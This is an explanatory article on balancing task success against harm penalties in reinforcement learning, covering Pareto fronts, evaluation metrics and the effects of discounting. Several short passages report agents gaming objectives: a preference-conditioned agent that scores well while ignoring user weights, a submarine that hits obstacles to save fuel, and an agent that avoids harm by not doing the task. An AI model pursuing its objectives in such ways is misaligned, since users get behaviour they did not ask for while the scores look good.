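# Balancing task completion against safety penalties in reinforcement learning

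## What does it mean for an agent to have competing objectives?

An agent has competing objectives when doing better on one means doing worse on another, so somebody has to decide how much of each to give up. In reinforcement learning, the agent is a computer program that learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. The reward is a number that the designer attaches to events, such as a point for each parcel delivered or a deduction for each second that passes. In most textbook problems this one number covers everything the designer wants, but that is seldom true of practical tasks. The operator of a delivery robot, for example, wants it to arrive soon and also to break nothing on the way. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) describes the same difficulty in wind farms, where running the turbines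 for maximum power wears out their parts, and in reservoirs, where storing more water for irrigation raises the risk of a flood.

### States, actions, rewards and policies

Researchers usually describe such problems as Markov decision processes, a model from 1950s operations research. The model consists of the states the agent can be in, the actions available in each state, the transition probabilities (how likely each next state is after a given action), and a reward for every transition. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action. If a robot's battery level affects what happens next, the battery level has to be part of the state.

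Suppose a robot must cross a storeroom to reach a goal. Its state is the square of floor it stands on, and its actions are moves to neighbouring squares. If its wheels never slip, each move has only one possible outcome. A reward of −1 for every step until it arrives makes short trips better than long ones.

A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses its action in each situation. It may name one action per state, or it may assign probabilities to several and leave the rest to chance. The return is the sum of rewards over a run, usually discounted:

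G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward after the first action, r₂ the reward after the second, and so on. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward's weight once for each step of delay. At γ = 0.9, a reward that arrives ten steps later counts for about 35% as much. In tasks that never end, a γ below 1 keeps the sum finite. A trip across a storeroom ends, so the designer can set γ = 1 and add up the rewards. This is the simplest way to begin, because discounting changes how much finishing early is worth.

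Chance may affect both the transitions and the agent's choices, so researchers compare policies by their expected return, the average over many runs. With a single reward, each policy has one expected return from a given starting point, so any two policies can be ranked or are tied. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2013), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, restate a classical theorem that in a single-reward, discounted process with no fixed end, at least one best policy depends only on the current state and never randomises. Neither the guaranteed ranking nor the theorem carries over to several objectives.

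### When the reward becomes a list

Suppose the designer of the storeroom robot also measures harm, meaning the damage, side effects or energy use that should stay low. Papers on constrained problems call this quantity "cost". The reward for each step is now a list of two numbers, one for time and one for harm. If the robot knocks over a crate and does 3 units of damage, the reward for that step is (−1, −3). This list is a vector, and a process with vector rewards is a multi-objective Markov decision process. The states, actions and transitions stay the same. The return becomes a list too, because rewards add up separately for each objective.

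Not everyone thinks a list of separate objectives is necessary. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, proposed the "reward hypothesis", that any goal can be expressed as maximising the expected sum of a single reward. As Roijers and colleagues point out, people can still have several aims under this hypothesis. It implies that someone can always combine those aims into one number beforehand without losing anything that matters. Doing so requires a utility function, a rule that turns a list of results into one number for how good they are to the user. Researchers disagree about whether the designer can write down the right rule before seeing what the agent is able to do, and whether standard methods can solve the resulting single-reward problem.

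In practice, most designers convert competing objectives into a single reward by trial and error. They assign a penalty to each bad event, train the agent, and adjust the penalties if they dislike how it behaves. Hayes and colleagues call this "a semi-blind manual process" because the designer sees only the few behaviours produced by the penalties they tried. *Objective-Behavior Alignment* (2026) adds, citing earlier experiments, that designers can end up fitting a reward to one learning algorithm and its settings, so the way rewards rank in one setup is a poor guide to how they rank in another.

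Combining objectives into a single number also loses information. Hayes and colleagues imagine a household robot that runs into a vase. If the robot learned from a single number, its designer can find out only that swerving would have lowered the value by, say, 3.451. If it had kept separate estimates, the designer could see that swerving would have cut the chance of breaking the vase to almost nothing and raised the chance of bumping into the dog by 0.5%. The designer could then consider whether the robot overestimated the risk to the dog or whether the design gave a harmless bump too much importance. *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues on similar grounds for keeping trade-offs among safety, fairness and efficiency explicit.

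The price of keeping the list is that some policies no longer have a ranking. If one policy is faster and another does less harm, the returns alone cannot tell us which is better. They do settle some comparisons, though, through the idea of dominance. Write Vᵢ(π) for the expected return of policy π on objective i. Policy π dominates policy π′ when

Vᵢ(π) ≥ Vᵢ(π′) for every objective i, and Vᵢ(π) > Vᵢ(π′) for at least one.

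This means π is at least as good as the other policy on every objective and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of results from all policies that no other policy dominates.

### Three routes to the goal

Suppose the storeroom robot can take three routes. The fast route runs straight through stacked goods, the middle route goes around the worst of the stacks, and the careful route follows the wall.

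| Route | Steps to the goal | Units of harm | Return (time, harm), with γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 4 | 10 | (−4, −10) |
| Middle | 10 | 4 | (−10, −4) |
| Careful | 16 | 0 | (−16, 0) |

No route dominates another. The middle route takes 6 more steps than the fast one and causes 6 fewer units of harm. The careful route takes another 6 steps and reduces harm by 4 more units. All three results lie on the Pareto front, and the table doesn't determine which route to choose.

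If a fourth route took 12 steps and did 6 units of harm, the middle route would dominate it, with 2 fewer steps and 2 fewer units of harm. The designer could therefore rule out the fourth route without knowing how the user weighs time against harm, provided the user prefers less of each. Roijers and colleagues find it hard to think of a sensible utility function that would violate this condition. But dominance depends on which objectives are measured. If the user also cared about noise and the fourth route were the quietest, adding noise as a third objective would mean the middle route no longer dominated it.

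A policy may also choose between routes at random. A robot that tosses a fair coin between the fast and careful routes averages 10 steps and 5 units of harm. The middle route dominates that policy, since it also takes 10 steps but does only 4 units of harm. A fair coin toss between the fast and middle routes averages 7 steps and 7 units of harm, which no single route dominates. Other odds give other averages, so allowing random choice turns a front of three points into one with infinitely many. A user might still reject such a policy, because no single run takes 7 steps and does 7 units of harm. Hayes and colleagues note that patients would probably object to a medical policy that picked their medicine at random.

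Memory can matter as well. The operations researcher Douglas J. White began much of the work in this area with *Multi-objective infinite-horizon discounted Markov decision processes* (1982), which extended to vector rewards the standard equations for solving a decision process backwards from its last step. White's version keeps the set of undominated results for each state instead of a single best value. Later researchers relied on these equations for decades, but Mifrani (2023), in *A Counterexample and a Corrective to the Vector Extension*, showed that they can fail under White's own assumptions. The counterexample has two states, two actions and three decisions, which makes 64 policies. A full search finds six undominated results, while White's equations produce thirteen, including (30.0, −7.8), which none of the policies can achieve.

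The equations can fail because they let the agent follow one plan if chance takes it to the first state and a different plan if chance takes it to the second. To keep to its plan, the agent has to remember which state it passed through, but White's policies depend only on the present state and the time. Mifrani proves that the equations hold if the agent may remember past states, or if every action has only one possible outcome, as in the storeroom. The problem never arises with one reward, because the best continuation from a state is the same however the agent got there.

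### Settling the conflict

The Pareto front narrows the choice of policies but does not settle it. Choosing among the remaining policies requires a judgement about how the objectives compare, which designers express in three main ways. With a penalty weight (λ), the designer multiplies harm by λ and subtracts the result from task reward, so that the agent maximises a single total. With a harm limit (d), the designer rules out every policy whose expected harm exceeds d, and the agent does the task as well as it can within that limit. With a priority order, the designer ranks the objectives and uses a lower one only to choose between policies that are equally good on all those above it.

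Eitan Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999) is the standard reference on harm limits. Its publisher, Routledge, describes the subject as a single controller with several objectives, such as delay and throughput in engineered systems, that minimises one cost while keeping the others within limits. Roijers and colleagues explain that any policy that breaks a constraint ranks below every policy that meets them all, however well it does otherwise. In their survey, they bring together scattered research on weights and other utility functions, and examine which assumptions about the user would justify each method. They reject treating the Pareto front as the solution by definition, since a smaller set of policies is enough if the user's utility function is known to be a weighted sum.

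### Real and apparent conflict

So far the robot's routes have been given, but a learning agent has to discover them. Its objectives may therefore appear to conflict only because it has not yet learned a policy that does better on one objective without doing worse on another. The conflict is real when no such policy is available.

Suppose that training has found only the fast route (4 steps, 10 units) and the fourth route (12 steps, 6 units). The designer sees that 8 extra steps avoid 4 units of harm, and concludes that avoiding each unit takes two extra steps. But the middle route, which training missed, avoids 6 units in 6 extra steps, or one step per unit. Half of the extra steps per unit that the designer calculated were therefore due to incomplete learning. Changing λ would not fix this, since the designer would only be choosing between the two routes already found. The robot needs to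 explore more, or to learn by a better method.

The learning method itself can prevent an agent from finding the better policy. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) shows this with a tiny decision process. In the first state, one action leads towards the reward through a second state, where the agent can act safely or harmfully. The ideal policy takes that action and then acts safely, earning a return of γ with no harm. Constrained Policy Optimization, a widely used algorithm, changes the policy in small steps. Whenever the policy exceeds the harm limit, the algorithm reduces harm as fast as it can, without regard to reward. An agent that still sometimes acts harmfully in the second state therefore never becomes more likely to go there, because doing so would raise expected harm. If it initially goes there half the time, its return can never exceed γ/2, half that of the ideal policy.

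Wagner and colleagues instead require each update to achieve only a fraction of the largest possible cut in harm, which leaves the agent room to learn the safe action first. They prove that an idealised version of this rule, for processes with finitely many states and actions, reaches zero harm wherever that is possible, and then the highest return compatible with it. The example is artificial, but they also report that in simulated robot tasks with zero-harm limits, the older algorithm often ends up causing little harm but performing the task poorly.

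Something similar may happen in language models that act through software tools. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) found that training for safety and helpfulness together only moved models along a single line on which safer models were less helpful, even though the training data contained strategies that scored well on both.

Finding one better policy is enough to show that a conflict is only apparent, but showing that a conflict is real requires ruling out every alternative. Mifrani could search all 64 policies of a toy problem, but a neural network can represent far too many policies to search. A curve drawn through the results of trained agents therefore shows only the trade-offs found so far, and the true front may lie beyond it. Hayes and colleagues describe an engineering example in which one group trained a controller to engage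 a wet clutch quickly and smoothly, using a single reward for both aims, and got acceptable results. A later group tried several utility functions on the same task, and some of the resulting policies were better than those the first group had reported.

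## How is a trade-off between task success and harm measured?

The simplest way to compare two training methods is to plot their results. Researchers run each trained policy many times, average its results on each objective and mark one point per policy, with time on one axis and harm on the other. They then remove the dominated points, which leaves an approximate Pareto front for each method. If the points on one method's front dominate every point on the other's, that method has done better.

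Hayes and colleagues recommend measuring each policy's returns in fresh test runs rather than plotting the learning algorithm's own estimates. Those estimates can be noisy or biased, especially when they come from a neural network. A user who relies on them may overlook the best policy because its estimated return is too low, and may choose one that performs worse than estimated.

The two fronts often cross, and nobody can draw them when there are more than three objectives. Researchers therefore also summarise each set of policies in a few numbers.

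### Hypervolume

The most widely reported number is hypervolume, the area or volume of results that a set of policies dominates, measured from a chosen reference point:

HV(S, r) = volume of the union of the boxes [r, v], for all v in S

Here S is the set of results, r is the reference point, and [r, v] is the box with r and v at opposite corners. The reference point is a result so poor that only improvements on it count.

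The reference point for the storeroom robot is 20 steps and 12 units of harm. Between 4 and 10 steps, only the fast route is available, and it does 2 units less harm than the reference, which gives an area of 6 × 2 = 12. Between 10 and 16 steps, the middle route does 8 units less, which adds 6 × 8 = 48. Between 16 and 20 steps, the careful route does 12 units less, which adds 4 × 12 = 48. The hypervolume is the sum of these areas, 108.

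Hypervolume rises both when policies improve and when they cover more of the Pareto front. *LEMUR* (2026) describes it as the only common measure that always gives a higher score to a set of policies that dominates another. When neither set dominates, the ranking can depend on the reference point used to calculate the hypervolume.

Suppose algorithm A finds the fast and careful routes, and algorithm B finds the middle and careful routes. Missing the middle route lowers A's score by 36, and missing the fast route lowers B's by 12, so B leads by 96 to 72. If the reference point moves to 20 steps and 40 units of harm, the full set scores 556. A still loses 36, but B now loses 180, so A leads by 520 to 376. The middle route's contribution stays the same because it is a 6 × 6 square enclosed by its neighbours. The fast route has no neighbour on its more harmful side, so its contribution extends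 to the reference point and grows as that point moves. The two algorithms tie when the reference point is at 16 units of harm, and A leads beyond that. *Dominance Move* (2017) gives a similar example, in which one set leads by 44 to 40 and then trails by 48 to 49 after the reference point moves.

Researchers commonly put the reference point slightly beyond the worst values on the front. *On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems* (2026) adds a tenth of the range on each objective, which for the robot gives 17.2 steps and 11 units of harm. The hypervolume is then 61.2, and the careful route alone accounts for only 4.8 of it, so an algorithm could miss the one harmless route and lose little of its score. In *A Toolkit for Reliable Benchmarking and Research in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Felten, Alegre and colleagues (2023)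 suggest using an estimate of the worst possible return, such as the lowest reward per step divided by 1 − γ. With −1 per step and γ = 0.99, this would be −100, far enough to make the extreme routes count heavily.

Neither convention is right for every user, so it helps to report results for more than one reference point. *Reward Dimension Reduction for Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does this for a lunar-landing task with five objectives. The proposed method outscored the unmodified baseline regardless of the reference point, scoring about eight times as much with one and about five times as much with another.

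Hypervolume is also hard to interpret because its unit, such as a "step-unit of harm", has no practical use. Hayes and colleagues trained policies to run a reservoir's dam and tracked both hypervolume and the average benefit to users. At one point in training, the benefit almost doubled while hypervolume rose by only 30%.

### Expected utility

The benefit in the dam example is the expected utility metric, which measures how well a set of policies would serve a range of users. For weighted sums, it is

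EU(S) = E_w [ max over v in S of w · v ]

Each w is one possible user's list of weights, which are non-negative and add up to 1. The formula takes the highest weighted sum that any policy achieves for each user, then averages these sums over users. It needs no reference point, but somebody has to decide how likely each w is.

If every weight on time from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the three routes score −4.70. Removing the middle route lowers the score only to −4.73, because it is the best choice only for users whose weight is between 0.4 and 0.5. Removing the fast route lowers the score to −6.20. But if all users have weights between 0.4 and 0.5, removing the fast route doesn't change the score, while removing the middle route lowers it by 0.27. An even spread of weights is therefore an assumption about who will use the robot, even though it may look neutral.

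A related measure, maximum utility loss, is the loss for the worst-served user. No user loses more than 0.55 if the middle route is removed, but a user who cares only about time loses 6 if the fast route is removed.

Both measures assume that each user gets the best policy in the set, which is reasonable if a person reviews the policies and picks one. Many recent systems instead train a single network that takes the user's weights as input and is supposed to adjust its behaviour to them. In *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning*, de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2026) point out that such an agent can score well while ignoring those weights.

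If a storeroom robot's dial were wired backwards, it would take the careful route when the weight on time is above 0.5 and the fast route when it is below. The formula above would still give it −4.73, because its set of results contains both routes, but its users would get −10.25 on average. *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids this problem by leaving out the maximum and averaging the utility of the policy that each w produces. Papers call both versions "expected utility", so readers need to check which formula a paper uses. De las Heras Molins and colleagues propose a separate test that uses rank correlation to check whether raising an objective's weight raises its return.

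### Sparsity

Sparsity measures the gaps between neighbouring policies on a front. For n policies,

Sp(S) = 1/(n − 1) × Σⱼ Σᵢ (sⱼ(i) − sⱼ(i+1))²

where sⱼ(i) is the i-th value on objective j after sorting. A lower number means a denser front, so a user can make finer adjustments. The measure does not register how good the policies are or how much of the front they cover. Because it squares the gaps, it also depends on units: recording harm in tenths of a unit would multiply the harm part by 100.

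The table gives all these scores for the full set of routes and for the sets with one route missing.

| Routes found | Hypervolume, reference (20, 12) | Hypervolume, reference (20, 40) | Expected utility, even weights | Sparsity (lower is denser) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 108 | 556 | −4.70 | 62 |
| Fast and careful | 72 | 520 | −4.73 | 244 |
| Middle and careful | 96 | 376 | −6.20 | 52 |
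| Fast and middle | 92 | 540 | −5.50 | 72 |

Losing the fast route lowers sparsity from 62 to 52, which counts as an improvement even though the user has one fewer option and gains nothing. *LEMUR* warns that a front that has collapsed to a single solution can score well on sparsity, so it reports sparsity only alongside hypervolume.

The same disagreement appears in experiments. Felten and colleagues compared four algorithms on the half-cheetah, a simulated running robot whose objectives are speed and low energy use. Two did better on hypervolume and expected utility, and the other two on sparsity. Reporting only one of these measures could therefore have made either pair look better.

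### Averages, whole runs and single steps

All of these scores start from each policy's average results, which may not be what the user cares about. A firm that sends a robot across the storeroom a thousand times a month may care about the monthly average, but a patient who has a treatment once cares about that one outcome. In a car crash, the force at a single moment matters, because many light bumps do not add up to one severe impact.

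These cases correspond to three places where a utility function u can enter the calculation:

- Scalarised expected returns (SER): u(E[G]). Average the returns over many runs, then apply u.
- Expected scalarised returns (ESR): E[u(G)]. Apply u to each run, then average.
- Returns of scalarised rewards (RSR): E[Σ γᵗu(Rₜ)]. Apply u to each step, then add up the steps and average over runs.

G is the list of returns from one run, and Rₜ is the list of rewards at step t. If u is a weighted sum, the three measures give the same answer. Otherwise, they can favour different policies.

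Suppose the storeroom's owner scores a result as minus the number of steps if harm is at most 5 units, and as −100 otherwise, and that the fast route causes 2.5 units of harm at every step. Under SER, the best policy takes the fast route one time in six and the middle route otherwise. It averages 9 steps and exactly 5 units of harm, so it scores −9. Under ESR, the same policy scores −25 because one run in six exceeds the harm limit, and the middle route is best at −10. Under RSR, the fast route is best at −4 because no single step causes more than 5 units of harm.

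Whether users care about average results or single runs affects which policies belong on the Pareto front. Röpke (2026), in *Thinking in Trade-Offs*, imagines a patient who wants a treatment to be both effective and comfortable, and who multiplies the two scores to get utility. Treatment A has equal odds of being fully effective but very uncomfortable (1, 0) or ineffective but fully comfortable (0, 1). Treatment B always gives (0.45, 0.45). A's average of (0.5, 0.5) dominates B, so a front based on averages would exclude B. Yet both outcomes of A have a utility of 0 for this patient, while B has a utility of about 0.20. For users who care about single runs, Röpke proposes comparing the full distributions of results and keeping a larger set of policies that includes the usual front.

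*It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) tests the three criteria on one problem. A small company assigns three tasks among three employees each day for 30 days, and every task exposes them to a toxic substance. The employees have skill levels of 0.75, 0.60 and 0.20, and the tasks have toxicities of 70, 25 and 10. A day's dose is (1 − skill) × toxicity plus random noise, and cannot fall below zero. On the most toxic task, the most skilled employee takes in about 17.5 units a day and the least skilled about 56.

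The utility function is an S-shaped curve for each employee, added up over the three. For RSR the curve drops steeply around 25 units in a day. For ESR and SER it drops around 400 units in a month, applied to each month's total under ESR and to the average total under SER. The resulting schedules differed:

- Under ESR, the employees switched tasks so that each ended the month near 400 units, although some exceeded the daily limit at times.
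- Under SER, the schedule rotated the two more skilled employees to keep them below 400 and let the third take far more.
- Under RSR, the employees mostly stayed on the tasks that matched their skills.

The dose formula shows why the RSR schedule is appealing. If the most skilled employee takes the most toxic task and the least skilled takes the mildest, the doses are about 17.5, 10 and 8 units a day, all well below the daily limit of 25. After 30 days, however, the first employee has taken in about 525 units. Mertens and colleagues describe the employees as safe under this schedule, but that seems to be true only for the daily limit.

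Mertens and colleagues also trained a policy on the product of all three utilities. This policy assigned the least skilled employee to the most toxic task even more often than the SER policy did. They conclude that the company needs more staff or better protection, a need that a manager looking at only one timescale might miss.

The experiment is small, with three random seeds and 50 test runs of the policies. Each criterion also had its own learning algorithm, which may account for some of the differences. Because the utility function adds up the employees' scores, two safe employees can outweigh one who is badly exposed. Whether to allow this is a decision about fairness that choosing a timescale doesn't settle.

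### Deep Sea Treasure

To find out whether an algorithm recovers the whole front, researchers need a problem whose front they already know. The usual choice is Deep Sea Treasure, in which a submarine starts in the top left corner of a grid and moves up, down, left or right to look for treasure on the sea floor. Each step scores -1 on the time objective. Reaching a treasure ends the run and adds that treasure's value to the reward objective. More valuable treasures lie further away, so each one is a different compromise between time and reward.

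*A Review of the Deep Sea Treasure Problem* (Cassimon, Eyckerman and colleagues, 2021) argues that the problem is too easy. The submarine can reach only 60 of the grid's 110 squares and has four actions, so an algorithm can store everything it needs in a table of about 240 entries. This makes the problem a weak test for a neural network. Moves are deterministic and the treasures stay in place, so the agent can memorise a path to each one. The paper also proves that hitting a wall or running out of time always leads to a dominated result, which shrinks the search further.

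Their alternative adds fuel as a third objective and lets the submarine accelerate instead of moving one square at a time. This raises the number of state-action pairs from 240 to as many as 355,740. A collision stops the submarine without using fuel, so an agent can save fuel by hitting something to brake. A test of safety would need to penalise this behaviour, but the three objectives do not include damage.

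"Deep Sea Treasure" refers to several different problems. Röpke's version has treasures worth up to 124, while the default map in MO-Gymnasium's *Deep-Sea-Treasure* goes up to 23.7. The default front is also convex (it bulges outwards), and users have to select the concave map. Algorithms based on weighted sums can miss policies on a concave front. Discounting also changes the returns, so hypervolumes from two papers are comparable only if the map, the reference point and γ all match.

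### What a good report includes

MO-Gymnasium, part of a toolkit that Felten and colleagues built to make such comparisons easier, contains more than 20 simulated environments with several objectives each. Every environment has a version number, which goes up whenever a change might affect results. A companion library, MORL-Baselines, has more than ten learning algorithms, and the group published its training results with the settings for each run.

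Where the true front is known, the software can supply it, and researchers can report how far an algorithm fell short of it. For simulated robots such as the half-cheetah, nobody knows the true front. Researchers then usually pool the best results from all the algorithms they tested and use those as the reference, so a loss of zero means only that no other tested algorithm did better.

Results also vary with the random seed, the number that fixes the chance events in training. Röpke ran several algorithms on Deep Sea Treasure with five seeds each, and measured how far each one's results would have to shift to match every policy it had missed. For an older algorithm called Envelope, the average was 28.6 with a spread of 46.8, so a single run could have made it look very good or very bad. Felten and colleagues used ten runs per algorithm and gave 95% confidence intervals, which took about three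 months of computing. However, their plotted half-cheetah fronts come from each algorithm's best run, so they may not be typical.

Task success and harm need separate scores, even when a benchmark also combines them, as SafeLife does in testing for side effects. If the storeroom's owner adds steps and harm together, the fast and middle routes both score 14, although the fast route does far more damage.

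A report on harm should also include results for an agent that does nothing. If a few crates would have fallen over anyway, that damage should be subtracted from the policy's harm score. The comparison also helps identify agents that avoid harm only by not doing the task. Standing still for 20 steps and taking the careful route both cause no harm, so only the task score can distinguish them, and it has to record whether the robot arrived. Otherwise, a robot that could end a run after one step would score 1 step and 0 harm, and would dominate all three routes. In the three-objective version of Deep Sea Treasure, Cassimon and colleagues prove that at least one policy on the true Pareto front never finds any treasure before time runs out.

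## How is completion time measured, and what does discounting do to it?

The storeroom robot's times have so far been counts of steps. Most learning algorithms instead maximise a discounted return, so the agent optimises a different quantity from the elapsed time its owner measures. Discounting can change which route is best, and it gives the agent an attitude to risk that the designer may not have intended.

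### Three scores for the same run

Suppose a run reaches the goal after T steps. A designer can score its speed in three common ways:

- Step count: T.
- Discounted goal reward: γ^T, a reward of 1 at the goal, discounted once for every step taken.
- Discounted step penalty: 1 + γ + … + γ^(T−1) = (1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ), the total charge when every step costs 1.

Some papers pay the goal reward on the last step itself, which gives γ^(T−1) and changes no ranking.

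| Steps to the goal | γ^T, γ = 0.99 | Step penalty, γ = 0.99 | γ^T, γ = 0.9 | Step penalty, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.961 | 3.94 | 0.656 | 3.44 |
| 10 | 0.904 | 9.56 | 0.349 | 6.51 |
| 16 | 0.851 | 14.85 | 0.185 | 8.15 |
| 100 | 0.366 | 63.40 | 0.00003 | 10.00 |
| 200 | 0.134 | 86.60 | below 0.00001 | 10.00 |

The goal reward and the step penalty rank runs the same way, because the penalty is (1 − γ^T) multiplied by a constant. They also rank averages over many runs the same way, as long as every run reaches the goal. Both scores barely distinguish between long runs. At γ = 0.9, a robot that takes 200 steps scores almost the same as one that takes 100, although its owner waits twice as long.

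The step penalty can never exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99. Researchers call 1/(1 − γ) the effective horizon and use it as a rough guide to how far ahead delay still affects the agent's choices. Discounting is gradual, so a reward that many steps away still keeps more than a third of its weight.

Agents learn at different speeds from the two discounted scores. In *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022) compared them on a chain of 60 states with the goal at the far end and γ = 0.95. The action gap, which is the difference in value between the best action and the next best, was about 0.0485 with the step penalty and 0.0024 with the goal reward, and the agent learned faster from the penalty.

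The gaps differ by a factor of 20, which is 1/(1 − γ), so multiplying the goal reward by 20 would make them equal. But scale is only part of the explanation. If all of the agent's estimates start at zero, it learns nothing from a goal reward until it reaches the goal by chance. A step penalty makes actions it has tried look worse than untried ones, which pushes it to explore the untried ones, including driving into the crates in a storeroom.

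The number of steps also differs from elapsed time when actions vary in length. Wang and Beltrame (2024), in *Variable Time Step Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Applications*, let a wheeled robot choose how long each action lasts. They measure energy by the number of actions and treat elapsed time separately. Their algorithm discounts once per action, however long the action takes. Under this rule, four one-second actions have a higher γ^T than ten actions of a tenth of a second each, even though they take four times as long.

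### The best route depends on γ

To isolate the effect of discounting on the choice of route, we keep harm as an undiscounted total and change only the score for time. When time is scored by the step count T, the robot maximises −T − λH, where H is units of harm and λ is the penalty weight. The middle route takes 6 more steps than the fast route but does 6 fewer units of harm, so it scores higher when λ is above 1. It also does 4 more units of harm than the careful route but takes 6 fewer steps, so it scores higher than the careful route when λ is below 1.5.

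With the discounted goal reward, the robot maximises γ^T − λH. The same comparisons give

(γ⁴ − γ¹⁰)/6 < λ < (γ¹⁰ − γ¹⁶)/4.

At γ = 0.99, the middle route is best for λ between about 0.0094 and 0.0132. At γ = 0.9, it is never best, because λ would have to be both above 0.0512 and below 0.0408. As λ increases, the robot switches directly from the fast route to the careful one at about 0.0471.

A supported policy is one that is the best choice for at least one set of weights, and discounting has left the middle route unsupported. The two limits on λ meet when γ⁶ = 2/3, so the middle route is supported only if γ is above about 0.935. Below that, the delay from 10 to 16 steps reduces the discounted reward so much less than the delay from 4 to 10 that a robot willing to give up the fast route would do better to take the careful route than the middle one.

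The effect is easier to see when the robot chooses its route at random. A robot that takes the fast route 40% of the time and the careful route otherwise averages 4 units of harm, the same as the middle route. It averages 11.2 steps, more than the middle route, so the middle route dominates it by step count. At γ = 0.9, however, its average goal reward is 0.374, compared with 0.349 for the middle route, so it dominates the middle route.

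Replacing γ^T with the step penalty leaves the robot's choices unchanged only if the designer also multiplies λ by 1/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, the robot then takes the middle route when λ is between 0.94 and 1.32. If a designer had set λ to 0.01 for a goal reward and kept that value after switching to a step penalty, the robot would return to the fast route. As γ approaches 1, the range approaches 1 to 1.5, the same as for plain counting.

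The choice of γ matters for benchmarks too. Abels, Roijers and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, wanted to test an agent whose weights change while it learns, but the original Deep Sea Treasure map had only two supported policies. They drew a new map on which, at γ = 0.95, every treasure is the target of a supported policy, each best for about 10% of the weights. An algorithm based on weighted sums should be able to find all of them, so missing one suggests that learning failed. Because this depends on both the map and γ, researchers who train at another γ need to check that every treasure still has a supported policy.

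Abels and colleagues also built Minecart, in which a cart collects two kinds of ore and burns fuel. At γ = 0.98 it has seven supported policies, including pairs that visit the same mine at different speeds. Time isn't one of the objectives, but speed still matters because discounting reduces the value of ore sold later and the engine burns a little fuel on every step. Accelerating, however, burns an additional five times that amount. In such a task, changing γ effectively changes the weight on speed.

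### Uncertain arrival times

Discounting can also make the agent prefer an uncertain arrival time to a certain one with the same average. Suppose one policy always takes 10 steps, and a second takes 4 or 16 with equal probability. Both average 10 steps. At γ = 0.9, the first policy scores 0.349 and the second scores (0.656 + 0.185)/2 = 0.421. The second scores higher because arriving 6 steps early raises γ^T by more than arriving 6 steps late lowers it.

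The size of this preference is easier to judge in steps. For any uncertain T, the certain arrival time with the same score is

log_γ E[γ^T].

*Shortest-Path Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Sparse Reward Tasks* (Sohn, Lee and colleagues, 2021) uses this formula to define the distance between two states when the path is random. For the gamble, the formula gives about 8.2 steps at γ = 0.9 and 9.8 at γ = 0.99. At γ = 0.9, the robot would even prefer equal odds of 4 and 30 steps, an average of 17, to a guaranteed 10.

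Economists call a gamble with a fixed prize and a random date a time lottery. DeJarnette, Dillenberger and colleagues (2020), in *Time Lotteries and Stochastic Impatience*, point out that anyone who maximises expected discounted utility must be risk-seeking about the date. In their experiment, with real incentives, almost all subjects violated this prediction. People's choices don't determine what a robot's owner ought to want, but they are a good reason not to assume that the owner is risk-seeking about completion time, as a robot that maximises expected discounted reward is.

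That taste for risk is hard to remove without giving up something else. DeJarnette and colleagues prove that, across a broad class of models, even one violation of risk-seeking conflicts with "stochastic impatience", the principle that a person with equal odds of winning a large or a small prize, one paid early and the other late, should want the large prize to be the early one. They propose either keeping the principle and changing how the model treats risk across periods, or dropping it and generalising expected discounted utility.

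A designer who cares only about speed can more simply take the logarithm of γ^T for each run before averaging. Since log γ^T is T log γ, this is the same as counting steps, and the gamble ties with the certain arrival. The designer could also choose a function that penalises late arrivals more heavily. In both cases, the utility function applies to whole runs, and standard algorithms that add up discounted rewards no longer maximise it directly.

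### Speed and reliability

The risk is more serious if the robot may never arrive. Suppose one policy reaches the goal in 4 steps 80% of the time and otherwise gets stuck, while another always arrives in 10. The first scores 0.8γ⁴ and the second γ¹⁰, so the unreliable policy scores higher whenever γ⁶ is below 0.8, or γ is below about 0.963. Their respective scores are 0.525 and 0.349 at γ = 0.9, and 0.768 and 0.904 at γ = 0.99.

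The step penalty gives the same answer as γ^T only if a failed run receives a total penalty of 1/(1 − γ). Designers have to set that penalty themselves, or a run that fails early will look fast. With γ^T, every run that never reaches the goal already scores 0.

Counting steps without discounting creates the opposite problem. A robot that is stuck forever runs up an infinite count, so every policy with any chance of getting stuck has an infinite average. Researchers in automated planning call a state a dead end if no policy can reach the goal from it. Their standard model is the stochastic shortest path problem, in which an agent tries to reach a goal at the lowest expected cost. The usual form of this model assumes that there are no dead ends. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (2012) extends it to cases where the agent can't be sure of avoiding them. The paper argues that if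 a dead end has infinite cost, the natural primary aim is to maximise the probability of reaching the goal.

*Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability* (2024) describes how to calculate the probability of reaching the goal. The designer sets the cost of reaching the goal to −1 and of every other move to 0, then minimises the total. This is the discounted goal reward with γ = 1, so a run scores 1 if it reaches the goal and 0 if it doesn't, however long it takes. A state is a dead end if its best possible score is 0. Lowering γ from 1 therefore trades reliability for speed, and the value of γ determines how much reliability is worth giving up for a faster run.

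Planners have also tried putting reliability strictly first and using cost only to break ties. This means choosing a policy with a one-in-a-million advantage in reliability even if it takes a thousand times as long. *An Exact Algorithm to Make a Trade-Off between Cost and Probability in SSPs* uses a less rigid criterion called GUBS (goals with utility-based semantics), which adds a fixed bonus for reaching the goal to a utility that falls as costs rise. This ranks any run that reaches the goal above any run that doesn't, without requiring the highest possible probability of success.

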